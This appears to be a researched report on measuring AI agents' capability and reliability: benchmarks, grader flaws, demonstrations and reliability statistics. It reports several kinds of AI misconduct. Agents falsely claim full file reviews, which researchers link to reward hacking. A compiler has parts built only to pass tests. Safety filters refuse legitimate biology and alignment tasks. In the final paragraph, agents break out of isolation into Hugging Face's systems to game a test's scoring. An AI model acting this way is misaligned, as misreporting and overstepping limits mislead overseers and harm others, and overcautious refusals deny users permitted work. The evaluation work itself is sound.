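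Google's benchmark scores may overstate how well Gemini 4 performs in daily work. Gemini 4 Argon beat GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE in the results Google published at launch. But *谷歌反击！Gemini 4 Argon性能比肩Astra，成本仅60%* (智东西, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that some Google employees found Gemini 4 weaker in practice than on benchmarks, particularly at some programming tasks. Remarks by unnamed employees are thin evidence, and OpenAI's claims need some discounting too. OpenAI described Astra as state of the art in software engineering, but Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored 164 in that area, behind Fable 5.1 at 167, on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Astra led the index overall.

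### Comparing an agent's work with an expert's

Work outside programming usually can't be checked by running tests, so somebody has to judge it. OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In a typical task, the agent gets instructions and some files and has to produce a finished product, such as a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. Another professional from the same occupation then compares the agent's version with a human expert's, both unlabeled, and picks the better one or calls it a tie.

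When OpenAI launched its GDPval test, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons, while GPT-5 scored 38.8%. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 reached 83.0% in March 2026. OpenAI wrote the test and reported these scores itself, though its first results ranked a rival's model above its own. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026).

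Artificial Analysis runs its own version on the 220 tasks OpenAI released publicly. According to its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, it gives each model a command line and a web browser, then compares the results in blind pairs. The comparisons produce Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, and the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. The second edition sets human experts at 1000. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-5.5 at 1531 and Claude Fable 5 at 1818. By the usual Elo formula, a judge would prefer GPT-5.5's work to a human expert's about 95% of the time.

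That figure is probably too high, because the judges are language models and may favour the kind of work that language models produce. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) cites an industrial benchmark on which a model's verdicts had a reliability of 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Human experts scored between 0.74 and 0.82 on the same cases. A constant preference for machine-made work would raise every model's rating against the human baseline without much affecting which model comes first.

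Astra rated below GPT-5.6 Sol on one test and above it on another, so one such rating is limited evidence of which agent is better. On this version of GDPval, Astra rated about 45 points below Sol, which means that the judges would choose Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have stopped too early. But on AA-Briefcase, a test built around projects of several weeks with thousands of source files, Astra rated about 90 points above Sol. Google's Gemini 4 Neon later took the lead on that test for presentation quality.

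Scores are much lower when work is graded against an absolute standard. GDP.pdf tests reasoning over professional documents, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Astra passed 31% of the time. Gemini 4 Neon passed 33.4% of the time at "high" reasoning effort but only 28.0% at the highest setting.

### Near-parity on one test, failure on another

In October 2025, a month after GDPval came out, the data company Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had done for money, in fields including animation, architecture, game development and audio production. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $630. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

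SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, published GDPx on 2 November 2026. It covers eleven fields where the firm expects AI to earn the most money, including chip design, law, finance, biology and software engineering. Fourteen specialist companies helped build it.

| Test | Run by | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | OpenAI | Work at least as good as an expert's | 47.6% (September 2025), 83.0% (March 2026) |
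| Remote Labor Index | Scale AI, Center for AI Safety | Projects a client would accept | 2.5% (October 2025) |
| GDPx | SemiAnalysis | Success on very hard specialist tasks | 12% (November 2026) |

The kind of work explains much of the gap between the 47.6% and the 2.5%. Progress between the tests can't explain it, because the two results date from about the same time. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which a language model can produce by writing text or code. Many of the freelance projects needed video, sound or three-dimensional models, and the agents of 2025 could barely inspect what they had made. Evaluators found poor-quality work in nearly half the deliverables and missing or incomplete files in about a third.

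The projects were also longer, and a client needs the whole project done properly. An architect's plan with one impossible staircase is no use, even if the other drawings are good. On GDPval, a flawed report can beat an expert's report that has worse flaws, so a 50% win rate doesn't mean that half the agent's reports were ready to send. The 2.5% is out of date as a measure of what agents can do, because every agent in that first round was at least a year old by late 2026.

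GDPx scores are low partly by design. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) discusses how to build tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time, and the best score of 12% suggests that its tasks are that hard. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Agents may still be useful to bankers and lawyers, because a test made only of tasks that defeat current models leaves out the routine work that agents could already do. GDPval uses tasks chosen to represent an occupation rather than to defeat a model.

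Refusals also lower the scores. The safety filters on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and a blocked task scores zero. A refusal is a failure for the customer, but it is weak evidence of what the model could do. Gemini 4 Carbon came first in biology, which Kan and colleagues attribute to weaker filters. Carbon also narrowly led in software engineering, while Astra led in materials science and in tasks that involve improving AI.

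GDPval's past scores are informative. It tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 with the same kind of comparison about six months apart, and the share of wins and ties more than doubled. Kan and colleagues call GDPval inadequate for today's models because OpenAI designed its tasks before agents were in wide use. It does have limited room to measure further gains, since a model already wins or ties 83% of comparisons. GDPx is too new to show a trend.

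### Auditing the tests

Some benchmark errors come from the agent's simulated environment. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, includes requests that the agent should refuse. Doing nothing leaves the database in the same state as a correct refusal, so an empty response counted as a success. An agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, according to a 2025 checklist for agent benchmarks. This error raises the scores of bad agents far more than those of good ones, which would earn most of those points anyway, so it makes progress look slower than it was.

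*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) audited 34 tools that four benchmarks give to agents and that are supposed to change data. Seven did not behave as described. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the tool for adding mobile data is supposed to work only on active phone lines. The line of code that enforces this had been disabled, so an agent could sell 40 gigabytes to a suspended customer and receive a success message. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers the fault, which suggests that it changed few published scores.

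They also found a more serious flaw in the grader for MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated medical records. Whenever an agent tries to change a record, the software returns a success message without changing the record. The benchmark's paper describes this simplification, but the agent cannot detect it, and the grader counts that message as proof. A high score therefore means that the agent sent properly formed requests. The flaw affects old and new models alike, so it distorts their scores much more than the measured improvement between them.

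Fixing individual faults won't show whether a score predicts anything beyond the benchmark. Patel and colleagues propose to rank agents partly by that. They suggest three checks, each harder than the last:

1. Rank the agents on some of a benchmark's tasks and see whether the ranking holds on the rest.
2. Rank them on one kind of equipment, such as chillers, and see whether the ranking holds on another, such as hydraulic pumps.
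3. Reword the tasks, rename the machines or add irrelevant details, and see whether the ranking survives.

Their main evidence is a competition in which 149 teams entered agents for industrial maintenance. The organisers compared the public leaderboard with results on hidden tasks. For planning, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams, where 1 would mean the same order. For carrying out the plans, the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the true figure could lie between −0.64 and 0.45. The public planning scores therefore had some predictive value, but the execution result is too uncertain to show whether the public execution scores did.

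The proposed score is an agent's average result minus two penalties. One is for a rank that shifts between the checks, and the other is for uneven results across tasks, measured by the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the results). The weights are still undecided. The second penalty would behave oddly on a benchmark with only passes and failures. Raising an agent's pass rate from 74% to 76% would cut the interquartile range from 1 to 0, removing the whole penalty.

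The underlying idea doesn't depend on that formula, and it applies to claims about progress as well as rankings. If a new model is better at programming in general, it should improve on different kinds of programming tests. Astra scored 19 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench and 8 points higher on questions about code, but showed no clear gain on DeepSWE.

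## What do public demonstrations of agents show?

Unlike benchmark scores, public demonstrations usually leave out an agent's failures, because developers choose the projects and tend to publish the ones that work. But demonstrations can be far more ambitious than benchmark tasks. In 2026 agents wrote a web browser and a compiler, and settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades.

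If outsiders can verify the result, a single success proves that the task is possible with that agent, that budget and that amount of human help. But it is little evidence of how often the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Someone who sees only the success can't tell this agent from one that almost always succeeds.

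### The browser

On 14 January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, announced that its agents had been building a browser from scratch. Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had worked for close to a week and written over a million lines of code. They ran mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Planner agents divided the project into tasks, and each worker agent took one task and sent back the finished code. An earlier design had failed. Its agents had equal roles and claimed tasks in a shared file, but twenty of them got through only about as much work as two or three, and they avoided the hard parts.

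Two days later, a programmer tried to compile the code into a runnable program and got 34 errors. None of the last 100 versions compiled cleanly, according to embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*. Cursor then added build instructions. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) describes following them on 19 January and getting a working browser. Google's home page was legible, but it had a huge plus sign near the search button.

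The two accounts describe different versions of the browser, so they don't conflict. Lin later explained in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor had deliberately let agents submit code with small errors. When it required perfect code every time, many agents tried to fix the same mistake and work stopped. Allowing small errors is a sensible way to run the project, but the code then needs a clean-up before release, and Cursor had announced the browser without pointing to a version that worked.

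The claim that the browser was built "from scratch" was also overstated. Lin told Willison (2026), in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that agents had chosen almost all of the outside code the browser relied on, including Taffy, which arranges parts of a page, and QuickJS, which runs JavaScript. One agent had added QuickJS because others hadn't finished the browser's own JavaScript engine, and an agent later switched JavaScript off. Lin blamed the instructions, which had no rule about using outside code, and said a later run with a list of banned libraries fixed the problem. Still, the browser wasn't just a wrapper around an existing one, because, as Willison pointed out, a wrapper wouldn't have made such obvious display errors.

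Nobody steered the agents during a run, and Cursor's system didn't allow it. But people rewrote the instructions between runs, and the first version's design could never have become a full browser. The week of unattended work came after about two months of experiments.

Experts criticized the code. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) quotes a maintainer of Servo, an open-source browser engine, who called it "a tangle of spaghetti". The consultancy Software Improvement Group gave it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability. The group also estimated that the code represented 110 person-years of work, but that figure covers 3.16 million lines, including borrowed code and test files, so it greatly overstates what the agents wrote. Thousands of agents may not have been necessary. Later that month, Willison (2026) described a simpler browser of about 20,000 lines that one person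 had built with a single Codex agent in three days.

### The compiler

Anthropic's demonstration followed in February. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a compiler for the programming language C. The 100,000-line compiler could compile Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

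Carlini left the compiler's code to the agents and worked on everything around it. Late in the project, the agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, so Carlini built a system that tested every change. Linux caused a different problem. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini solved this with GCC, a widely used compiler that people had written over decades:

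1. A program picked most of the Linux files at random and compiled them with GCC.
2. It compiled the remaining files with the agents' compiler.
3. If Linux then failed to run, the fault lay in the second group, and the program narrowed it down by moving files over to GCC.

Each agent could now look for a different bug. Without this idea from a person, the project might have stalled.

The finished compiler needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the demonstration in the video used GCC's tools to assemble the final program. The programs it compiled also ran more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but mostly failed.

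Anthropic published the code with its full history, so outsiders could check much of this. In a review titled *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), the engineer behind the compiler system LLVM, called the compiler a milestone for the industry and compared it to the work of a strong undergraduate team. Lattner found nothing new in the design. Some parts seemed to exist only to pass the tests, and the public list of bugs suggested that the compiler did worse on programs outside those tests.

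Lattner also questioned whether the agents had worked independently of existing compilers. The agents had no internet access, but the model's training data almost certainly included the code of GCC and LLVM, and observers found passages that closely resembled existing files. The compiler's agents may have borrowed code from memory, which is much harder to trace than the browser agents' use of libraries.

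Browsers and compilers suit agents unusually well because both have detailed public specifications and large sets of existing tests. Cotra thinks that in March 2026 agents already had a time horizon of more than 100 hours on projects specified this precisely, far above METR's figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on ordinary software tasks.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving algorithms, depends even more on people to set up each problem, but Google has put its results to use. According to Google Cloud, a better method it found for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

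Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists later gains:

- Spanner, Google's large database system, writes 20% less surplus data to storage.
- A program that corrects errors in DNA sequencing leaves 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants.
- A model for planning the flow of electricity finds workable solutions 88% of the time, up from 14%.
- The logistics company FM Logistic plans routes 10.4% more efficiently, which saves over 15,000 kilometres a year.

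Outsiders can't verify the 0.7% because they can't inspect Google's data centres. But Google has good reason to measure it properly, since a scheduling method that wasted computing would cost it money. A senior director at PacBio, which makes DNA sequencing machines, has publicly confirmed the improvement in accuracy. However, the percentages describe particular components, so the 20% figure does not apply to Spanner as a whole.

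### Proofs that a computer has checked

OpenAI's mathematical results are the most impressive demonstrations so far. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The equations describe how fluids move. The proof shows that, under these equations, a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can develop a vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. Real fluids can't do this, so the equations must stop describing them accurately at that point.

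OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff and agents divided the work:

1. Staff gave every open Millennium problem to groups of agents. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups for a proof that the fluid always stays smooth and others for a disproof.
2. Staff also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these, a similar question about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours.
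3. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.
4. Staff used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model during the work.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the solution 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

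According to OpenAI, the agents supplied the mathematics, while people chose the problems, suggested an intermediate step and decided where to use the computing power. The human contributions took expertise but were a small part of solving a problem that had been open for about 90 years.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were close behind OpenAI, or arguably ahead. They had solved a related fluid problem, and OpenAI launched its effort after hearing rumours that turned out to be about their work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a line of work it learned about from him and Alpöge. An OpenAI researcher told Scientific American (2026) that the company had not used the pair's prompt or proofs. OpenAI concedes that anonymised data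 from their use of its products might have helped train its models, though it considers this unlikely. The dispute affects who deserves credit, and perhaps how much of a head start the agents had, but not whether the proof is correct.

Lean settles that question, provided the theorem it checks is the one the developer announced. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) found that the first formal theorem in OpenAI's October proof was slightly too weak to establish the existence of this theory, which is part of the mathematics of particle physics. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, and also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof.

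A proof can also pass checking without giving experts any new understanding. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that an earlier OpenAI paper spent pages on routine setup and then introduced its central idea as if it were obvious. OpenAI seems to accept the point. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and leaves outside experts to organise the work of understanding them.

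### A shop run by an agent

In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. It chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while people did the physical work. The task had no set end point, and no program checked the results. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let staff talk it into discounts and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

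In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase. With newer models and better tools, the shop had mostly stopped making losses. Part of the improvement came from simple procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The agent remained easy to manipulate. That same month, journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded a version in their newsroom to give away much of its stock, including a PlayStation. These models were more than a year old by December 2026, so the losses are weak evidence about current agents. But Anthropic reported a continuous run, including the bad weeks, which makes the trial better evidence of everyday performance than a polished demonstration of success.

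### Costs and missing attempts

| Demonstration | Reported cost | Other attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | "Trillions of tokens", no price | Earlier designs failed; Cursor gives no count of runs |
| Compiler | Just under $20,000 | Earlier Claude 4 models did worse |
| AlphaEvolve | None given | Google gave results for a set of mathematical problems, but no failure count for its infrastructure work |
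| Navier–Stokes | "Millions of dollars" | OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem, then moved agents to this one |
| Shop | Trading losses in the first phase | Anthropic reported the whole trial |

Carlini reports that Anthropic's previous Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large sets of tests but couldn't compile any big real project, and Opus 4.6 wrote one that could compile Linux. Since the project stayed much the same, this is decent evidence that the models improved, although Carlini's methods may have improved too. The $20,000 covers only the use of the final model, not Carlini's time or the earlier attempts.

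Google DeepMind (2025) reported something close to a success rate for AlphaEvolve in mathematics. On more than 50 open problems, the agent matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

OpenAI was slower to provide such figures. In the summer of 2026 it published ten proofs and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that its newer model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems by late September. In October, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing the number of problems attempted along with the results. The average result had used about as much computing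 as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so the millions spent on Navier–Stokes were far from typical.

### When one success is enough

Unreported failures matter less in mathematics, where one success can justify many failed attempts. Suppose an attempt costs $2,000 and only one in fifty succeeds. Each proof then costs $100,000 on average, which is still cheap for a problem that experts have failed to solve for a decade. A computer can discard the 49 failures at little cost. Similarly, Google can discard thousands of bad scheduling methods from AlphaEvolve and use the good one for years.

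A shop can't discard its failures, because each one costs money or annoys a customer. The browser and the compiler are different again. Chrome and GCC already exist and are free, so the agents' versions are valuable mainly as evidence of what agents can do on other projects. For that purpose a success rate would be very useful, and neither demonstration provides one. (The UK AI Security Institute does report repeated runs: in December 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run.)

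Less spectacular projects have produced more useful software. Besides its browser project, Cursor had an agent make video rendering in one of its products 25 times faster, and it accepted that code for release. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) describes eight projects in which scientists used agents to repair or rewrite research software. The maintainers of at least two established tools adopted the changes. The scientists had to check everything because the agents often expressed confidence in work with obvious errors. The agents produced first versions quickly, but fixing the last few faults often took the most work.

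## How often do agents fail, and do they notice?

Suppose an agent has to get all 100 steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it finishes 37% of such tasks (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90%. A difference that hardly anyone would notice on a single step becomes large over a long task. The same arithmetic helps explain why 80% time horizons are so much shorter than 50% ones.

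### Mistakes that agents repair and mistakes they repeat

The calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the task, but a coding agent that introduces a bug will often run the tests, read the error message and fix it. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of those mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps leave a mistake unrepaired. It then finishes about 90% of the 100-step tasks, the same share as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes but repairs none.

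The calculation also assumes that the hundredth step is no riskier than the first. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of coding agents whose performance fell faster and faster as the conversation grew. The agents reread files they had already processed and repeated tool calls that had already failed. In another study they cite, web agents completed 40–50% of short tasks but under 10% of the same tasks when these were placed inside a longer history, even though the history fitted in the context window. Both studies are from 2025, so current agents may do better.

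Failures also tend to repeat, as they did in METR's tests of GPT-5. An agent that misreads a chart or misunderstands a rule will probably do so again on the next attempt. For four of the models in the office test by Artificial Analysis, items that the model got wrong on every attempt accounted for between 29% and 54% of its lost points. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, found the same on one type of task, where 11 of 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts.

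### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show which failures repeat, so researchers also use pass@k and pass^k. Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent solves in at least one of k tries, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k.

Suppose two agents try each of ten tasks four times. Agent A always solves four of the tasks, never solves another four, and has a 50% chance on each try at the remaining two. Agent B has a 50% chance on each try at all ten.

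| | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 59% | 41% |
| Agent B | 50% | 94% | 6% |

Agent B is better for finding a proof, where one success is enough, while Agent A is better for processing refunds, provided the company finds out which four tasks it can handle. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) argues for the kind of reliability that refunds require, on the grounds that users want an agent to solve a task without repeated requests. It also cites research showing that agents can become more capable without becoming comparably more reliable.

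### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people can answer in about a minute. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 groups, each with four close variants of the same question. The researchers asked each question six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, or 16 times out of 16.

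| Model | One try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the stricter measure. If errors occurred at random, a model with a 97.8% success rate would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than that because it kept failing the same few questions. Four tries at a question instead of one raised its score by only 0.1 points. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model missed on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

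These figures don't show that models are less dependable than people, because nobody asked one person the same question 16 times. Kelly and colleagues instead put one question from each group to four people. Individual answers were right 91% of the time, and all four people were right on only 86 of the 136 questions. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, which makes the test harder for models than a random set of easy questions would be.

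About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, which was also the main cause of lost points in the office test. More reasoning barely helps with this. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its score on all 16 tries fell by 42 points in mathematics and rule-following but by only 3 points in vision. An agent that works from screenshots may therefore keep misreading them even if it reasons for longer.

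The test consists of single questions, with no tools or chain of actions, so it is closer to measuring one step of an agent's work than a whole task. Models are improving quickly on it. GPT-6 Astra failed to get all 16 right in 16.6% of groups. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed within three months, failed to do so in 7.6%, though the margins of error for the two scores overlap slightly.

### Repeated trials of whole tasks

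Agents are much less consistent on longer work. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to an application. In each task, the agent talked to a simulated customer, who revealed some facts only when asked, and changed records in a simulated database. A program checked the records and marked the attempt as failed if a required change was missing or the agent had changed something it shouldn't have. Each agent tried every task 20 times.

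Artificial Analysis ran a smaller test of the same kind, with five tries at each of 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents. Its *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) gives a headline score that counts a question only if all five tries succeed, because someone still has to check answers that are right only some of the time.

| Test | Model | One try | Every try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks, 20 tries | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
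| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Spreadsheet analysis, 5 tries | GPT-5.5 | 66% | 50% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 54% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 41% |

On the business tasks, GPT-6 Astra looks slightly worse than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a single try, which is what an ordinary benchmark score measures, but it solved more than twice as many tasks on all 20 tries. Sol solved 86.8% of the tasks at least once, but only 36% of its successes were on tasks that it never failed, compared with about 80% of Astra's. A company could run Astra a few times on each kind of request, hand over the kinds it gets right, and expect few surprises. A few good runs from Sol would be much weaker evidence that it will keep succeeding.

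The business test included no Google model, and the spreadsheet test used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google has since replaced with the Gemini 4 family. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 81% of the spreadsheet questions at least once but only half of those on all five tries, so its problem was consistency more than ability.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models show a similar split in programming. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test on unfamiliar software projects, GPT-6 Astra got full credit on 36 tasks in at least one of five runs, and on 15 of those tasks in all five. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 47 and 9. Opus is the better choice for somebody who can run the agent several times and has a good way to test the results, while Astra is probably better for somebody who can run it only once. Average scores can completely hide this kind of inconsistency. Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied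 more from run to run than any other model's, but its overall score was the most stable because the ups and downs cancelled out.

Many failures involve a mistake the agent could have repaired. In 97% of Astra's failed business tasks, the main problem was that it did not recover after a tool returned an error, a lookup found nothing or an action was not allowed. Agents sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. In 57% of the spreadsheet test failures that Artificial Analysis classified, the agent settled early on a wrong interpretation and defended it to the end.

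### Do agents know when they have failed?

Agents usually don't notice their errors, or at least don't tell the user about them. In the office test, agents reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation in 349 of the 400 finished attempts that contained an error (87%). Some of the errors were small, since the test took off points for individual items. Many of these reports were probably honest mistakes, because an agent that has misread a 3 as an 8 has no sign that anything is wrong.

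That excuse doesn't apply when an agent claims to have read a file it never opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models by asking them to review sets of files, for example to check a billing service for security flaws. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Google's in Antigravity's command-line tool and Anthropic's in Claude Code. All the files fitted in each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

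By that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report was misleading because the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

| Model | Read part of every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
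| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |

Gemini refused three of the five reviews on security grounds, so its row covers only the other two and isn't comparable with the rest.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Requiring agents to share the work with helper agents led them to read more files, but agents that still didn't complete the review were no more honest about it.

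Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame. If a grader sees only a convincing report, reinforcement learning rewards the report whether or not the model did the work, which is a form of reward hacking. They did not test this, but OpenAI has given a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

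These rates are probably higher than those in everyday use. The researchers made the reviews demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the figures to all agent work. They did not test any GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models.

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, September 2026), a study of how well agents report their progress, has some better results for GPT-6 Astra. The study used τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and required agents to end every message to the customer with a label for the task's stage. The labels meant roughly "need more information", "ready to act", "changed something but not finished" and "completed". A program determined the correct label from the state of the simulated system.

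Older models lost track of their progress once they started to act. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 labelled over 90% of messages correctly before acting but only 6% to 12% mid-task. When they were wrong, they usually named a stage they had already passed, and less often claimed completion too early. In one run, a GPT model measured a customer's connection at 27.5 megabits per second and declared the job finished, although the task required at least 200.

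Astra labelled every mid-task message correctly, so it never claimed at those points to have finished. But when a task was complete, it said so only 48.1% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 had the same tendency. (Astra's figures come from a second scoring, which removed formatting around its labels that the strict scoring had rejected.) Part of the shortfall may be a matter of wording, since agents often waited for the customer to confirm that the problem was gone. Reporting completion late wastes a little time but doesn't hide a failure, as reporting it too early can.

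Astra's accuracy here doesn't mean that it would notice a misread figure, because an unfinished step is easier to detect than an error in a finished one. Asking another model to judge the report may not help either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that language-model judges tend to take a confident closing message as evidence of success. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone and computer apps, agents that announce when they are done claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. Checking the files or database avoids this problem, because the agent's wording doesn't affect the result.

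### When delegating saves time

Agents don't reliably flag their own failures, so users have to do checking that would otherwise be mostly unnecessary. The time spent checking largely determines whether delegation is worthwhile.

Let T be the time a person needs to do a task, and p the agent's chance of success. Without the agent, the task costs the person T. With it, the person spends time on briefing and checking, and then does the whole task by hand in the share of cases, 1 − p, where the agent fails. Delegating saves time on average if:

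briefing + checking + (1 − p) × T < T

Subtracting (1 − p) × T from both sides leaves:

briefing + checking < p × T

OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Even at that success rate, an agent can still save time on average on a three-hour task, as long as briefing it and checking its work take less than 0.46 × 180, or about 83 minutes. No success rate would have saved time on the ten-minute spreadsheet repair, because briefing the agent and checking its work took eleven minutes.

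The rule assumes that the user catches every failure, throws the work away and starts again. It also ignores the agent's price and any time the user spends waiting. Changing these assumptions moves the limit:

- **The failed work is partly usable.** If it saves 30% of the time needed to redo the task, the limit for the three-hour task rises from 83 minutes to 112.
- **Some failures slip through.** If the user misses one failure in ten and each missed failure later costs ten hours to put right, the limit falls to 60 minutes.

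A user can also run the agent again instead of taking over. This makes sense if the next attempt's chance of success is greater than the time needed to check it divided by the time the user would need to do the task. With a 40-minute check on a three-hour task, that chance has to be above 22%. But it is usually lower after a failure, because agents often fail the same task again. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 64% of the spreadsheet questions on one try and 81% in at least one of five, so four more tries solved only about 47% of the questions it had failed. If its attempts had been independent, they would have solved 98% of them.

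### When a failure costs more than the lost work

Under the rule, a failed attempt only wastes time, but an agent with access to accounts and files can also do damage. During tests in 2026, some agents acted outside their assigned scope. Smyth and colleagues mention one case in which agents that should have run in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a test's scoring.

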